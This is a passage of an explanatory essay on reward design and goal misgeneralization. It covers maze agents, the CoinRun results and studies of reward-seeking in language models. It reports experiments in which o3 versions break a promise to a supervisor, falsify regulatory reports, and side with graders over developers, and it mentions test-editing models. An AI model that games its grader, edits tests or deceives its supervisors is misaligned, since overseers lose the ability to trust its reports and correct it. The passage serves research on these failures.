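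Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent currently falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls short when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those mazes. They prove that if a policy's largest shortfall in any maze is within some tolerance of the smallest achievable, the policy is also within that tolerance of optimal for any mix of mazes. In the corner task, every version of the method they tried worked when 1 percent of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a harder task with keys and chests, their most flexible version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the shortfall from experience. The reward must also be correct in the unusual mazes, which the designer may never have considered.

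Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined what agents do when training leaves a choice completely open. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for 108 agents in total. Each training maze contained only one object. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

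The agents' choices were quite consistent, although they could have chosen at random. Using a single score for each object, Brown and Young correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked, and reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences. The agents' behaviour in new situations therefore depended on their training history and on which features their networks picked up most easily, neither of which the linear program includes.

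### Language models that follow the grader

The CoinRun and maze agents were small networks in simple games, but Højmark and colleagues looked for a related problem in large language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend, which they call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions can act identically and earn the same reward, so even a very wide gap does not favour the second model.

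To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which graders reward one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The more closely the copies' behaviour follows the graders' supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

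They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say graders reward finishing the task | Documents say graders reward honesty |
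|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. A test about falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar result. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, even on trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. Their response to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

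In a further check on Redwood's test-editing models, switching the grader's supposed preference on one style choice changed the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the test-editing version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the test-editing version.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the difference in the late version is too large to dismiss easily.

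In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues note that even with a perfect grader, a model could misbehave where nobody is grading it. More varied training helped in CoinRun, but it might also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as it does in a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*.

No one seems to have directly tested whether a linear program's gap predicts anything about a large model's behaviour. Abel and colleagues' learning experiment used only a small grid. The language models in these studies learned from graders and unit tests, and nobody had calculated a start-state gap for those rewards.

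### Is the reward to blame?

One reply is that these are failures of modelling or generalization, and that the reward worked as intended. The linear program guarantees only that, in the modelled environment, a deterministic policy with the highest start-state value is acceptable. The guarantee doesn't cover actions outside the model or what a neural network learns.

The reply is right about CoinRun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people intend, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the objective is perfect. CoinRun is a case of misgeneralization, because the fix was to change the levels the agents trained on rather than the reward.

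The camera example is harder to classify. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with loopholes, because designers usually have to fix the reward in the first case and the environment in the second. But it also calls the boundary fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task. Alice could stop basing the reward on the camera image or install a camera that the robot can't cover.

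The reply doesn't work for the delivery robot. Alice's model includes the far side of the road and both actions there, and the robot correctly works out which action earns more. It drives into traffic because that action earns more under the reward with the widest gap. The program's claim is still true, but only because Alice had to list the policy that drives back as acceptable.
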